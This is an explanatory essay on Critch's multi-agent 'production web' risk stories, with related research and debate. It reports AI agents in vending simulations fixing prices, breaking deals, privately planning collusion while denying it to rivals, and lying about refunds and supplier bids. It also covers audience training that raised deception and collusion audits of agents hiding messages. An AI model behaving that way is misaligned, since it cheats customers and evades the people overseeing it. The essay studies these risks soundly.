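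All three paid $1.50 for each bottled drink. Reece (2026), quoting the news site TechCrunch, reports that Sol suggested a minimum price of $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

A simple example shows why that cent was tempting. Suppose 300 customers buy from the cheapest machine and divide equally between machines with the same price:

| What the sellers charge | Profit of the seller that proposed the deal | Profit of each other seller |
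|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $65 | $65 |
| One charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $192 | $0 |
| All end up at $1.51 | $1 | $1 |

This resembles the game in which boards drop their alignment check-ins. AI agents can evidently propose and accept agreements quickly, as Critch expected of automated companies, but they don't necessarily keep them. So the slowdown that Kosoy hoped AI managers could negotiate would probably need penalties or promises that the agents could check.

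Claude Opus 4.6 also fixed prices with competitors in the Arena, Futurism reported. Andon Labs found price fixing less often in Claude Opus 4.8, then more often again in its successor, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only one of three models in an Arena test to initiate price collusion. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

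NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that in separate business simulations Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to collude. In one run, Fable 5 privately planned to match a rival's prices while telling the rival that it couldn't and wouldn't fix prices, so someone who checked only the messages between companies would have missed the plan.

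Opus 4.6 also told a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't, and misled suppliers about its purchase history. Opus 5 invented bids from other suppliers while setting its record in the single-player test, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Days before the press reported this, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models. The description and the test result could both be accurate if a model that is honest in most situations becomes less honest when its instructions mention only money.

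Competition would spread such behavior only if it were profitable, and the evidence on that is mixed. The title of Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) summarizes one case as "Better Alignment, Worse Performance". But Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with honest tactics against a model that lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The outlet relied on a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a page that tracks news about the company, reports that Fable 5 colluded more than Opus 4.8 but still did poorly. These comparisons can't separate the effect of honesty from that of general ability, because the models differ in many ways.

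The simulations may also exaggerate what the models would do with real customers. Fable 5's output described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", so the model had apparently identified the setting as a simulation, in which nobody would lose any money.

Price-fixing is also a different danger from the one in Critch's stories. A cartel raises prices and usually sells fewer goods, whereas the production web makes too much and sells it cheaply. Courts that apply the consumer welfare standard can readily punish a cartel. The Arena is therefore better evidence that AI agents can make deals without people, and at people's expense, than that those deals would lead to runaway production.

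### Training AI systems to win customers

The vending machine agents received instructions to make money, but nobody trained them on the results. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when someone does. They trained language models to do well with simulated audiences in three settings, where the models wrote sales pitches, election messages or social media posts. They then compared how often the models produced deceptive or harmful text:

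| Setting | Gain in success | Increase in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behavior |

The models became more deceptive despite instructions to stay truthful. The increases are relative, so their importance depends on the starting rates. If 2% of posts had initially contained disinformation, a 188.6% increase would bring the figure to almost 6%.

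El and Zou's result supports one of Critch's less obvious claims, that a company can become dishonest without anyone wanting it to, because training can favor dishonesty when it wins customers. The result also weakens the hope that owners could control AI managers just by telling them what not to do, since owners also have to look at what the training rewards.

These experiments used a simulated audience, whose preferences determined what the models learned. Real customers might stop buying after discovering that a product didn't match its description, which would reward honesty over time. In a closed production web, most customers would be companies that could test what they bought, so companies might become more honest with each other without treating people any better.

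### Whether AI agents prefer AI partners

Besides speed, a preference for AI-written text might draw automated companies together. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had language models choose between two texts about the same thing, including product descriptions and summaries of research papers, one written by a person and one by a model. The models mostly favored the versions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Laurito and colleagues warned that markets where AI makes many of the decisions could put human workers at an unfair disadvantage.

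Part of this could be good judgment if the models' texts were better, so Laurito and colleagues also asked people to choose. Other researchers later published a critique, and the reply was partly about those human judges. People's taste is an imperfect standard, however, since people may prefer a text that is no more accurate or useful.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-analyzed the data to see whether models favor their own writing over that of other models. It compared how often each model chose text from each source and found no detectable preference for a model's own text. For a production web, a shared taste for model-written text would matter more than each model's preference for its own writing, because companies running on models from competing developers could all favor each other's offers over offers written by people.

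The effect on the economy depends on the share of purchases AI makes. Suppose AI buyers choose an AI-written offer over an equally good human one 60% of the time, and human buyers choose each equally often. AI-written offers then win 51% of all sales if AI makes 10% of purchases, and 59% if it makes 90%. This advantage is noticeable but far from enough to create a closed economy, and a human-run company could remove it by letting a model write its offers.

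Speed may be a stronger attraction. In 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where AI agents acting for customers buy from AI agents acting for businesses. The buyers strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, so businesses gained more from answering quickly than from making a better offer. Critch and Russell describe a similar preference, except that these buyers often got a worse deal. Human-run companies could again keep up by automating their replies, but that would take them a step closer to becoming automated themselves.

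### Measurements that would test the story directly

None of these businesses comes close to a production web. Andon Market could lose all its money without harming anyone except Andon Labs. People make its goods, own its building and staff its counter, and its owners can close it whenever they like. Better scores would not change this, because a shop can be very profitable and still depend completely on human suppliers.

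A more direct measure would be the share of an AI-run company's spending that goes to other AI-run companies. Andon Labs could calculate this from Luna's bank records. The share is probably close to zero, since Luna's two largest known costs are rent and wages. A rising share across many companies would be an early sign of the trade network in the stories.

The share would have to be very high before people became unnecessary. Suppose every AI-run company spends the same share of its money on other AI-run companies. If we follow a dollar back from one supplier to the next, the chance that it has passed only through AI-run companies is:

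| Share spent on AI-run companies | After 3 suppliers | After 10 suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

Even at 90%, most long supply chains would still include a human-run company. Spending can also be a misleading measure, because a cheap part may be essential. Researchers would therefore need to record both how much money goes where and which inputs no AI-run company can supply.

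It is also useful to track how often owners overrule their AI manager. Readers of an online discussion asked Andon Market for a log of which decisions people had made, which would be more informative over a year than over a week. But fewer interventions could mean that the manager had improved or that the owners had stopped paying attention. To tell the difference, owners could review a random sample of decisions each month. If they overruled 50 decisions in 1,000 at first and only 5 in 1,000 a year later, but the reviews still found 50 in 1,000 that they would have reversed, they would be losing control of the company.

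The Arena could also test the disagreement between Critch and Christiano about how much check-ins hurt a business. Andon Labs could run the same model on every machine and make half the agents wait a day for a person to approve any price change. If the supervised agents earned almost as much as the others, boards would have little reason to drop check-ins. If the supervised agents regularly went bankrupt, Critch's account of why boards stop checking would look much stronger, at least for businesses where prices change every day.

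## Which AI research areas Critch ranked as most helpful

Four months before the production web stories, Critch (2020) published *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which scored ten established areas of AI research out of 10 for how much they would help prevent disasters of this kind. The scores grew out of his work on *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, which examines 29 research directions. He called the scores entirely subjective and said he had made almost no allowance for other researchers' opinions.

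Critch scored each area in three ways. Helpfulness is how much new work in the area would reduce existential risk, after allowing for harmful uses. Educational value is how much someone worried about that risk would learn from the area. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks humanity needs, however fashionable the area is.

| Area | What researchers try to do | Helpfulness | Educational value |
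|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Make the reasoning of AI systems understandable to people | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability | Make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do | 8 | 3 |
| Computational social choice | Use algorithms to turn many people's preferences into group decisions | 7 | 7 |
| Fairness | Make automated decisions meet definitions of fairness | 6 | 5 |
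| Human-robot interaction | Improve how people and machines, usually robots, deal with each other | 6 | 7 |
| Side-effect minimization | Stop AI systems from doing unintended damage during a task | 4 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Develop the mathematical theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several AI agents that interact with each other | 2 | 6 |
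| Preference learning | Teach AI systems what people want | 1 | 4 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keep AI systems reliable in conditions unlike their training | 1 | 4 |

The two lowest-ranked areas are close to what many alignment researchers do. Critch argued that companies would pay for both anyway, since products have to work outside the laboratory and advertisers want to know what people like. He called contributions to alignment generally unhelpful to human survival, because they would let companies release powerful systems sooner and leave less time to negotiate treaties.

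### Showing that rules are feasible

Critch thought technical research could help most by preparing for what he called governance demands. These are social and political pressures for AI to have or avoid some large-scale effect, such as "AI technology should be fair" or "AI technology should not lead to human extinction". Legislators are reluctant to require something that looks impossible, so a company can resist a demand by claiming that nobody knows how to meet it. That claim is easier to maintain when the methods are ten years away than when they are one year away.

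Researchers can weaken that excuse by publishing methods before the demand arrives. Critch considered this the most important thing a computer scientist could do for human survival, and hoped his readers would try to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years. He warned them not to exaggerate how complete their solutions were.

The top scores follow from this. Interpretability research could let governments check the reports that companies give them in story 1c. Critch thought its most important use might be helping rival companies or countries cooperate by letting them see into each other's AI systems.

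Critch compared the accountability of technology companies with that of drug companies. Most companies are not allowed to make synthetic viruses, and those with permission must follow safety procedures and admit outside auditors. In 2020 he saw no comparable public rules for a dangerous algorithm that a company kept in its own laboratory.

Social choice matters in Critch's forecast because he expected developers to sell well-aligned AI systems widely instead of hoarding them. The resulting economy would move too fast for people to monitor, so algorithms would have to hold other algorithms to account, on principles that people could broadly accept. Critch called it "a terrible idea" to leave questions of social choice to future AI, because people who hadn't studied those questions couldn't tell whether the answers were reasonable. Kosoy and Shulman, however, later hoped to delegate such work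 to aligned AI systems.

Critch connected fairness to extinction risk by pointing out that it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say. He also had a tactical reason to support the field. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he said computer scientists had only recently begun to discuss how their work could do harm. He thought people who get angry at colleagues for worrying about unfair loans instead of extinction would slow that change down.

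Critch gave side-effect research a middling score because most of it dealt with accidents, in which one system damages something during its task. He was more worried about harm to outsiders from several systems interacting, as in the production web, because courts find it harder to punish harm when no single party is responsible.

Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, objected in the comments on Critch's post that many governance demands don't deserve to succeed. Established companies, for example, can capture a regulator and get rules that are lenient on them and strict on newcomers. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands. But he valued imperfect rules such as Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, because they established that governments may limit what companies' systems do with information about people.

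### A million operations

Agent foundations has the highest educational score, but its helpfulness score is low because a better theory of decisions could also help advertisers manipulate people. To show why the theory matters, Critch listed six kinds of event that could each happen at least a million times. They include a person handing a task to an AI system, an AI system building or upgrading an AI system, and an hour in which AI technology exerts more control over the Earth than humans do.

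Suppose that any of these events could lead to extinction. Critch calculated that to be just 55% sure that a million of them will all be safe, we need each to be about 99.99994% safe. This is correct:

0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ 0.549

He then wrote that to keep total damage from a million operations below 100 units, each operation may cause at most 0.00001 units. The limit should be 0.0001, because a million times 0.00001 is only 10. The error makes his standard ten times too strict but doesn't affect the argument.

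The time it takes to reach a million depends on what is being counted. People could hand a million tasks to AI systems within minutes, but a million hours is 114 years.

Ordinary testing can't establish this level of safety. If a system passes 1,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 330 trials. To show with the same confidence that it meets Critch's standard, they would need about 5 million trials without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only if conditions stayed the same. Critch raised this problem himself, and gave it as his main reason for valuing the study of out-of-distribution robustness as education.

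### Why multi-agent learning scores only 2

In 2021 Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10 for helpfulness, but still called it a promising area for researchers concerned about extinction. The score was low because he expected companies to use the results mainly to run fleets of fast-interacting machines. He thought the most helpful projects were those that get separately trained agents to cooperate while they compete, since this could prevent destructive conflicts. But even these projects could help machines to cooperate or collude "at the exclusion of humans", which is what happens in the production web. AI sellers in Andon Labs' simulation gave a small example of such collusion when they agreed on minimum prices.

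His 2021 recommendation was largely to learn from the field, which fits its educational score of 6. The field can also include valuable projects despite the low score. One reader pointed out that Critch's table doesn't distinguish areas that make little difference from areas that do both good and harm.

This doesn't fully resolve the tension. In his 2021 reply to Kosoy, Critch listed multi-agent learning among the existing fields he wanted people to study, and said he had promoted it heavily in his previous post. That seems inconsistent with the score of 2 he gave it.

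### Objections to the lowest scores

Christiano thought Critch's question about the million operations was basically the one robustness researchers work on, which is whether a system will still have a property once it is in use, when people can test for that property only beforehand. He also questioned the claim that such research mostly speeds up release. Critch assumed that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so better research brings the release date forward and leaves reliability unchanged. Christiano suggested that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

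A simple example shows the difference. Suppose reliability and speed both start at 0 and improve by 1 point a year, and extra research raises the gain in reliability to 1.5 points:

| When the company releases the system | Without extra research | With extra research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 5 | After 5 years, with reliability 5 | After 3.3 years, with reliability 5 |
| Reliability and speed add up to 10 | After 5 years, with reliability 5 | After 4 years, with reliability 6 |

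Under Christiano's rule, the research still makes the release earlier, but by less, and the released system is safer. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in release decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly right.

Christiano later noticed that this fits badly with the production web, where boards accept less reliable managers to gain speed. Critch answered that companies do have a threshold, but by default they set it to benefit their own stakeholders, and it may be far below what humanity needs to survive. They did not take the question further, partly because companies keep much of the information about their release decisions confidential.

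Christiano also defended alignment research, arguing that AI systems are less likely to do things nobody wants if developers can control what the systems try to do. Critch had said alignment might help humanity survive either as a metaphor for governing AI worldwide or as a means of controlling powerful systems built to make the world safer. He compared the second to taking over the world. Christiano replied that aligned systems could also help people negotiate and draft agreements, and that this is far from a takeover.

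Critch argued that increasing everyone's power to act doesn't make society healthier. He wanted developers to design AI systems to fit into society from the start, by making them transparent and visibly fair, so that people have less reason to fight over what the systems do.

Two commenters used Critch's own standard to dispute his ranking. Nisan, a LessWrong user, argued that better alignment methods would legitimize the very basic governance demand that companies not sell products that do what literally no one wants. Rohin Shah expected most governance demands to be for AI systems with some loosely described property, such as fairness. To meet such a demand, developers have to train a system to have the property and then make sure it keeps it in new situations. The first task is close to preference learning and the second is robustness, the two areas Critch gave a score of 1.

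This argument seems to hold even on Critch's own assumptions, and he has a good reply only if companies will do the work unprompted. They have a strong incentive to make products reliable for customers, but much less to make them protect everyone else.

### Where researchers should work

Shulman doubted that research on multi-agent learning would be particularly helpful, because he expected aligned AI systems to do that research. Christiano supported many ways of helping society cope with future challenges, but wrote that multi-agent learning and social choice would not be among his top priorities. He preferred improving institutions directly and making AI better at the tasks most useful for guiding society.

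Shah thought the choice between alignment and coordination mattered less than which of the two a person found more interesting. Critch agreed emphatically. He said he wanted more newcomers to work on coordination but had never wanted existing alignment researchers to quit. His agreement is hard to reconcile with his table, where social choice scores seven times as high as preference learning. If the scores were proportional to the good a researcher could do, someone would have to be seven times as productive in preference learning to justify choosing it. He probably meant the scores as a rough ranking.

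Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, questioned whether regulators were waiting for research. Such companies have to document every step of development, and a regulator can audit the records and keep the product off the market. He thought governments could apply the same rules to powerful AI systems without a technical breakthrough. Events in 2026 partly support him, since Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit outside evaluators while accountability research was still far from solving the problems Critch had described.

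*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an online essay from 2026, goes further and argues that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in research. It reports that in 2023 industry met with the European Commission about AI seven times as often as civil society did. Research can show that a rule is feasible, but that won't help much if legislators hear mainly from the companies that oppose it.

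### Whether the neglect forecasts are coming true

Critch expected every area to be less neglected in 2030 than in 2020:

| Area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Side-effect minimization | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 5 | 4 | 3 |
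| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Fairness | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 |

These forecasts affect what a newcomer should study. If we multiply helpfulness by neglect, which Critch didn't do, interpretability ranks second using the 2020 figures, behind accountability. Using the 2030 figures, interpretability drops to joint fifth and social choice ranks second.

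The forecasts are hard to check because Critch never defined how much progress humanity needs. He was right that preference learning would attract commercial interest, as companies have trained chatbots on people's ratings of their answers since at least 2022. A score of 0 should mean that the methods are adequate, but El and Zou found that training models to please an audience also made them more deceptive.

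Multi-agent learning raises the same difficulty. Developers now routinely let AI agents work and trade with each other, and funders support research on how such agents could cooperate. Yet in Andon Labs' simulation, one seller broke the price agreement it had proposed. If zero neglect means that researchers can make competing agents keep their promises and respect outsiders, the field needs much more progress to reach it by 2030.

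Critch expected interpretability to advance because developers would need it to improve their own products, and it has advanced. In 2025 Anthropic traced some of the steps by which one of its models produced its answers, but people needed hours to make sense of the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the method captured only part of the computation. An auditor of a company that makes millions of deals a day would need a far faster method, so a score of 2 by 2030 looks optimistic.

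Social choice has had less practical influence on AI. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help draft principles for a chatbot, a modest step toward the broadly accepted rules Critch had in mind. But when AI companies paused their training in 2026, their executives decided when to stop and restart. Critch's forecast of 4 for social choice, which implies that much of the work would remain undone, seems more realistic than the lower scores he gave interpretability and multi-agent learning.

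## How cooperative AI and multi-agent risk research took up the stories

Critch wanted his stories to change what AI researchers work on. Many people have linked to the stories, and some have borrowed their ideas, but that doesn't necessarily bring people or money to the problems he described. Some research that looks like a response to the stories began before he published them.

### Cooperative AI came first

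*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, December 2020) proposed a research field close to Critch's concerns more than three months before the stories appeared. The first draft dates from August 2019. Allan Dafoe then directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, and his seven co-authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They wanted AI research to help people and machines "find ways to improve their joint welfare". This requires understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments they can rely on, and building institutions such as norms and laws.

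In one of their examples, car A wants to cross several lanes of heavy traffic, and car B would make room if it knew that A would keep moving and not stay in B's lane. If A has no way to commit to this, B may refuse, although both could have gained. The boards that drop their alignment check-ins have a similar problem.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch praised the paper as a rare meeting of researchers who worry about extinction and those who study many interacting agents, and he hoped for more such "crossovers". When Christiano complained that the stories didn't explain why the companies fail to bargain, Critch answered that he had cited Dafoe's work to point to the explanation. So the stories drew on cooperative AI rather than the reverse, but Dafoe and colleagues also had contact with Critch, whom they thank in their acknowledgments.

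They also warned that agents can use cooperative skills to exclude or coerce others, and a production web would be an extreme case. Better cooperation between AI systems therefore protects people only if the systems or their rules include people among those who must benefit.

### Who links to the post

LessWrong lists the posts and comments that link to *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, both on its own site and on the EA Forum, a related site for people interested in effective altruism. By mid-2026 there were nearly 140. Counting posts that appeared on both sites twice, the full years compare like this:

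| Year | Links to the post |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 26 |
| 2022 | 39 |
| 2023 | 38 |
| 2024 | 16 |
| 2025 | 13 |

Works that linked to the post include a June 2021 survey on AI existential risk scenarios and the *Threat Model Literature Review* of November 2022. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings ideas from biology and the social sciences into AI safety, also linked to it, as did MATS, which trains new safety researchers and listed the post in a 2024 curriculum.

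A link shows only that someone thought the post worth mentioning. Still, the decline in links after 2023 is informative because research on groups of AI agents was growing. That growth probably came mostly from the spread of AI agents, not from people discovering Critch's post.

### Critch's concerns in a catalog of multi-agent risks

The Cooperative AI Foundation started in 2021 with about $15 million to fund work on cooperative AI. Its first technical report was *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). The report's 44 authors include researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many universities, and three of them had worked on the 2020 paper.

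Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents want and what people want from them. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to work together. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as between sellers who should be competing. They identify seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, including poor information and selection pressures.

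None of the ten categories is a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), but much of the production web fits into them:

| In the production web stories | Closest category |
|---|---|
| Boards drop check-ins that all of them would rather keep | Conflict, with a lack of commitment and trust |
| Faster companies replace slower ones | Selection pressures |
| Companies make deals at people's expense | Collusion |
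| The network pursues production although nobody planned this | Emergent agency |

The report also supports Critch's main doubt about single/single alignment. It cites his 2020 paper with Krueger and the cooperative AI paper for the claim that aligning each AI agent with its own party doesn't prevent conflict if the parties' interests diverge. Kosoy had accepted this point, so it doesn't settle her dispute with Critch.

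Hammond and colleagues recommend testing AI agents together, because developers mostly test them one at a time. They also want researchers to work out who is responsible for harm that no single AI system caused, a problem close to the one that opens Critch's stories.

Some of this testing has begun. *Colosseum* (2026) presents a way to audit collusion among AI agents that are supposed to cooperate. It cites the 2025 report alongside work on AI agents that divide up markets or hide messages to each other in ordinary text. Such tests could catch two AI managers who secretly agree to work against their owners. They would be less useful against the production web, where companies can trade openly and each deal may look harmless.

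*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Krueger co-wrote, is closer to the stories as a whole. It extends the worry from the economy to culture and government, which have so far served people partly because they depended on people taking part. This goes further than Critch's stories, which contain little about culture and present governments mainly as regulators that fall behind.

### The steel company that stops waiting for quotes

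Grey and Segerie (2025) also retell the production web story in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter for the AI Safety Atlas, an introductory textbook from the French Center for AI Safety. They credit both Critch's post and his version with Russell, but leave out the term RAAP.

Their version starts with machines that already exist, such as self-driving tractors, warehouse robots and trading algorithms. Companies then automate one department at a time. Where robots can't yet do the work, management software hires people through gig platforms and sends instructions to their phones, for example to move 47 boxes to a loading dock. This makes the early part of the story more believable, because companies needn't wait for better robots, but it also means they still need people for physical work.

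An automated steel manufacturer shows how the trade network forms. Its software requests iron ore quotes from hundreds of suppliers. Most take hours or days to reply, but a few automated ones reply within seconds. Within months the manufacturer buys only from the automated suppliers, because delays cost money.

For iron ore, the delay would probably cost very little. If a supplier takes a day longer to reply, the manufacturer can order a day earlier and store one more day's supply. At 8% interest a year, the extra day's stock costs about 0.02% of its price in interest, plus a little for storage. A human-run supplier that charged 0.1% less could still win the order. Speed would matter more for urgent repairs or for goods whose prices change by the minute, so the network might form there first.

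The retelling also answers Christiano's question about what happens to taxes in Critch's stories. Several governments tax the automated economy heavily and share out the money, which improves people's lives and gives them less reason to resist. Other governments require human oversight, but the companies threaten to move abroad or turn themselves into DAOs. Countries also sign agreements to slow automation, but these fail because any country that cheats gains a large advantage.

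Grey and Segerie add that the law requires AI systems to write out their reasoning, which officials can read, but they can't keep up with the data behind it. The story stops before anyone dies. It can continue with a sudden disaster or a slow decline, which the chapter calls a "bang" and a "whimper".

### Extinction by industrial dehumanization

Critch returned to the subject in October 2024 with *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He now called the danger "extinction by industrial dehumanization", and he was far more pessimistic than in 2021. He gave an 80% chance that someone would develop AGI before the end of 2029, and split the risk of extinction as follows:

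| | Loss of control over an early AGI | Industrial dehumanization |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it causes extinction | 35% | A further 50% |
| When most of the danger falls | Before 2030 | 2030 to 2040 |
| When the last people die | Before 2040, in most cases | 2040 to 2050, in most cases |

That leaves a 15% chance of survival. It also implies that if humanity gets through the first danger, it still has a 77% chance of dying from the second, since 50 is 77% of the remaining 65.

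In 2021 Critch put the probability of a race to the bottom between cultures at 10% or more and of a takeover by a single power at 3% or less. The categories aren't quite the same, but both estimates have risen a lot, and his estimate of the danger from an early AGI has risen faster. He bases his forecast of when AGI will arrive on years of study and private forecasting practice, and says debate is unlikely to change it, which leaves readers little to check. His 50% estimate for industrial dehumanization rests partly on a new argument about people.

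In the 2021 account, boards regret what they are doing but can't agree to stop. Critch now expects 1 to 10% of people to accept the replacement of humanity willingly, an attitude he calls "successionism". Some people may care more about their own goals than about who survives, while others may dislike humanity, love an AI partner, or regard AI systems as our children. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are comfortable with human extinction if it serves other goals.

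Critch's acquaintances may not represent the field, and some may have been provoking him or talking about a distant future. A small group of developers could still have far more influence than its size suggests.

Successionism makes the story less dependent on misaligned AI. An AI system that obeys an owner who doesn't mind humanity dying out is aligned with its owner, and the result is still a disaster. This avoids much of Kosoy and Christiano's objection to the original stories. But it again raises the question of why the people who care least about humanity would gain power over everyone else, which Christiano asked about Critch's two cultures.

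The dates make this harder to answer. If successionists start with 5% of the world's wealth in 2030, their wealth would have to grow about 34% faster every year than everyone else's for them to own half of it by 2040. Saving a little more than other people would not be nearly enough, so they would need a much larger advantage or many imitators.

One commenter pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power, so the harder task would be to convince them that extinction is coming and to agree on what would prevent it. AI could help with both by making forecasts and evidence easier to check, and if the decline took many years, people would have time to use that help. The objection is good if the danger comes from a small minority, but weaker against the original stories, in which even boards that see the danger can't stop alone.

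### Why Critch turned to health care

Critch divides industries into a machine economy and a human economy. The machine economy includes mining, construction, power and freight, which machines need in order to build and maintain other machines. The human economy includes health care, farming, education and entertainment, which serve people. He wants governments around the world to protect the human economy permanently, with help from the companies in it.

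Critch's plan is to make humanity a special interest group. An industry that earns its money from living people has a reason to lobby for laws that keep them alive, and if it gains enough from AI, it may also have the means. He calls this regulatory capture on humanity's behalf.

Critch chose health care partly because China and the United States would be less alarmed by each other's progress in medicine than in education or entertainment, which can serve as propaganda. Doctors also have to look after people while respecting their right to refuse treatment, a problem that AI developers face too. With Jaan Tallinn and Nick Hay, he founded HealthcareAgents.com, a company that collects patients' medical records, researches their questions and helps them prepare for appointments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, where Critch volunteers, has also begun giving grants to for-profit companies without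 taking a share in them.

The plan is attractive because health care needs people. A hospital that replaced all its staff with machines would still need patients, whereas a closed network of mines and factories would need nobody. The industry also has political experience and makes up nearly a fifth of the American economy. But its influence depends on patients, insurers or governments being able to pay. If people's share of the world's wealth shrinks, the industry shrinks too, perhaps just when they need its help.

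Farmers may be better allies than hospitals in one respect. They need the land and clean water that the companies use up in the stories, so they would have a reason to object much earlier.

A commenter asked how people could keep control of regulation without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that they had to keep some power to avoid extinction. Health care appealed to him because people still have influence there as the final customers. His plan is therefore meant to preserve power that people already have rather than recover it once they have lost it.

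Other commenters criticized the division into two economies. One argued that machines can grow so much faster that any industry serving only humans would soon be too small to matter, whatever its share at the start. People would then survive only if machines, or whoever controls them, chose to share the benefits. Another doubted that industrial decline would kill anyone, because technology powerful enough to replace every industry could probably kill everyone sooner, by accident or on purpose. Critch answered that his 35% already includes cases in which an AI system escapes control and then builds an economy without people. His answer avoids counting those cases twice, but it doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse AI they still control.

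A later reviewer said the post didn't make a full case for the plan and probably hadn't persuaded anyone to work on health care for Critch's reasons. The post is clearer about Critch's own priorities. He was spending one to one and a half days a week on keeping AI under control, and most of the rest on problems he expected to become obvious only in five to ten years.

### Whether the subject stayed neglected

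In the 2021 comments, Critch predicted that for "the next 3-5 years at least", people worried about extinction from AI would neglect multi/multi questions, which involve many human parties and many AI systems. One of his main reasons was that alignment researchers such as Christiano doubted the value of the work he recommended. That minimum period ended between spring 2024 and spring 2026.

Critch seems to have been right for most of that time. In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that researchers had "systematically underappreciated and understudied" the risks from many advanced agents. Their publisher exists to promote the subject, so it has an interest in calling it neglected, but they also point out that most AI safety work deals with one system at a time. They explain this differently from Critch, saying that few groups of advanced agents were in use and that researchers still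 had plenty of unsolved problems with single agents. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch said that effective altruists were neglecting what happens to industry after AGI, though he was judging his own forecast.

Research on multi-agent risk also grew. The Cooperative AI Foundation had been funding research since 2021. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed keeping AI agents' markets partly separate from the human economy, so that trouble in one would spread less easily to the other. Andon Labs began letting AI sellers compete with each other. By early 2026, *Colosseum* could draw on several methods from existing work on collusion among AI agents.

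Growth alone doesn't show that the neglect has ended, because AI safety as a whole has also grown. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 researchers worked on many-agent problems in 2021 and 200 worked on everything else. If these numbers rose to 60 and 1,200, six times as many people would be studying many-agent problems, but their share of all researchers would still be just under 5%.

The answer also depends on what counts as multi/multi. Collusion tests usually check whether AI agents secretly work against the wishes of whoever runs them. Critch asked how thousands of owners with conflicting interests, each with an obedient AI system, could agree on limits and keep to them. As of late 2026, research on groups of AI agents is hard to call neglected, but his question still appears to receive much less attention.
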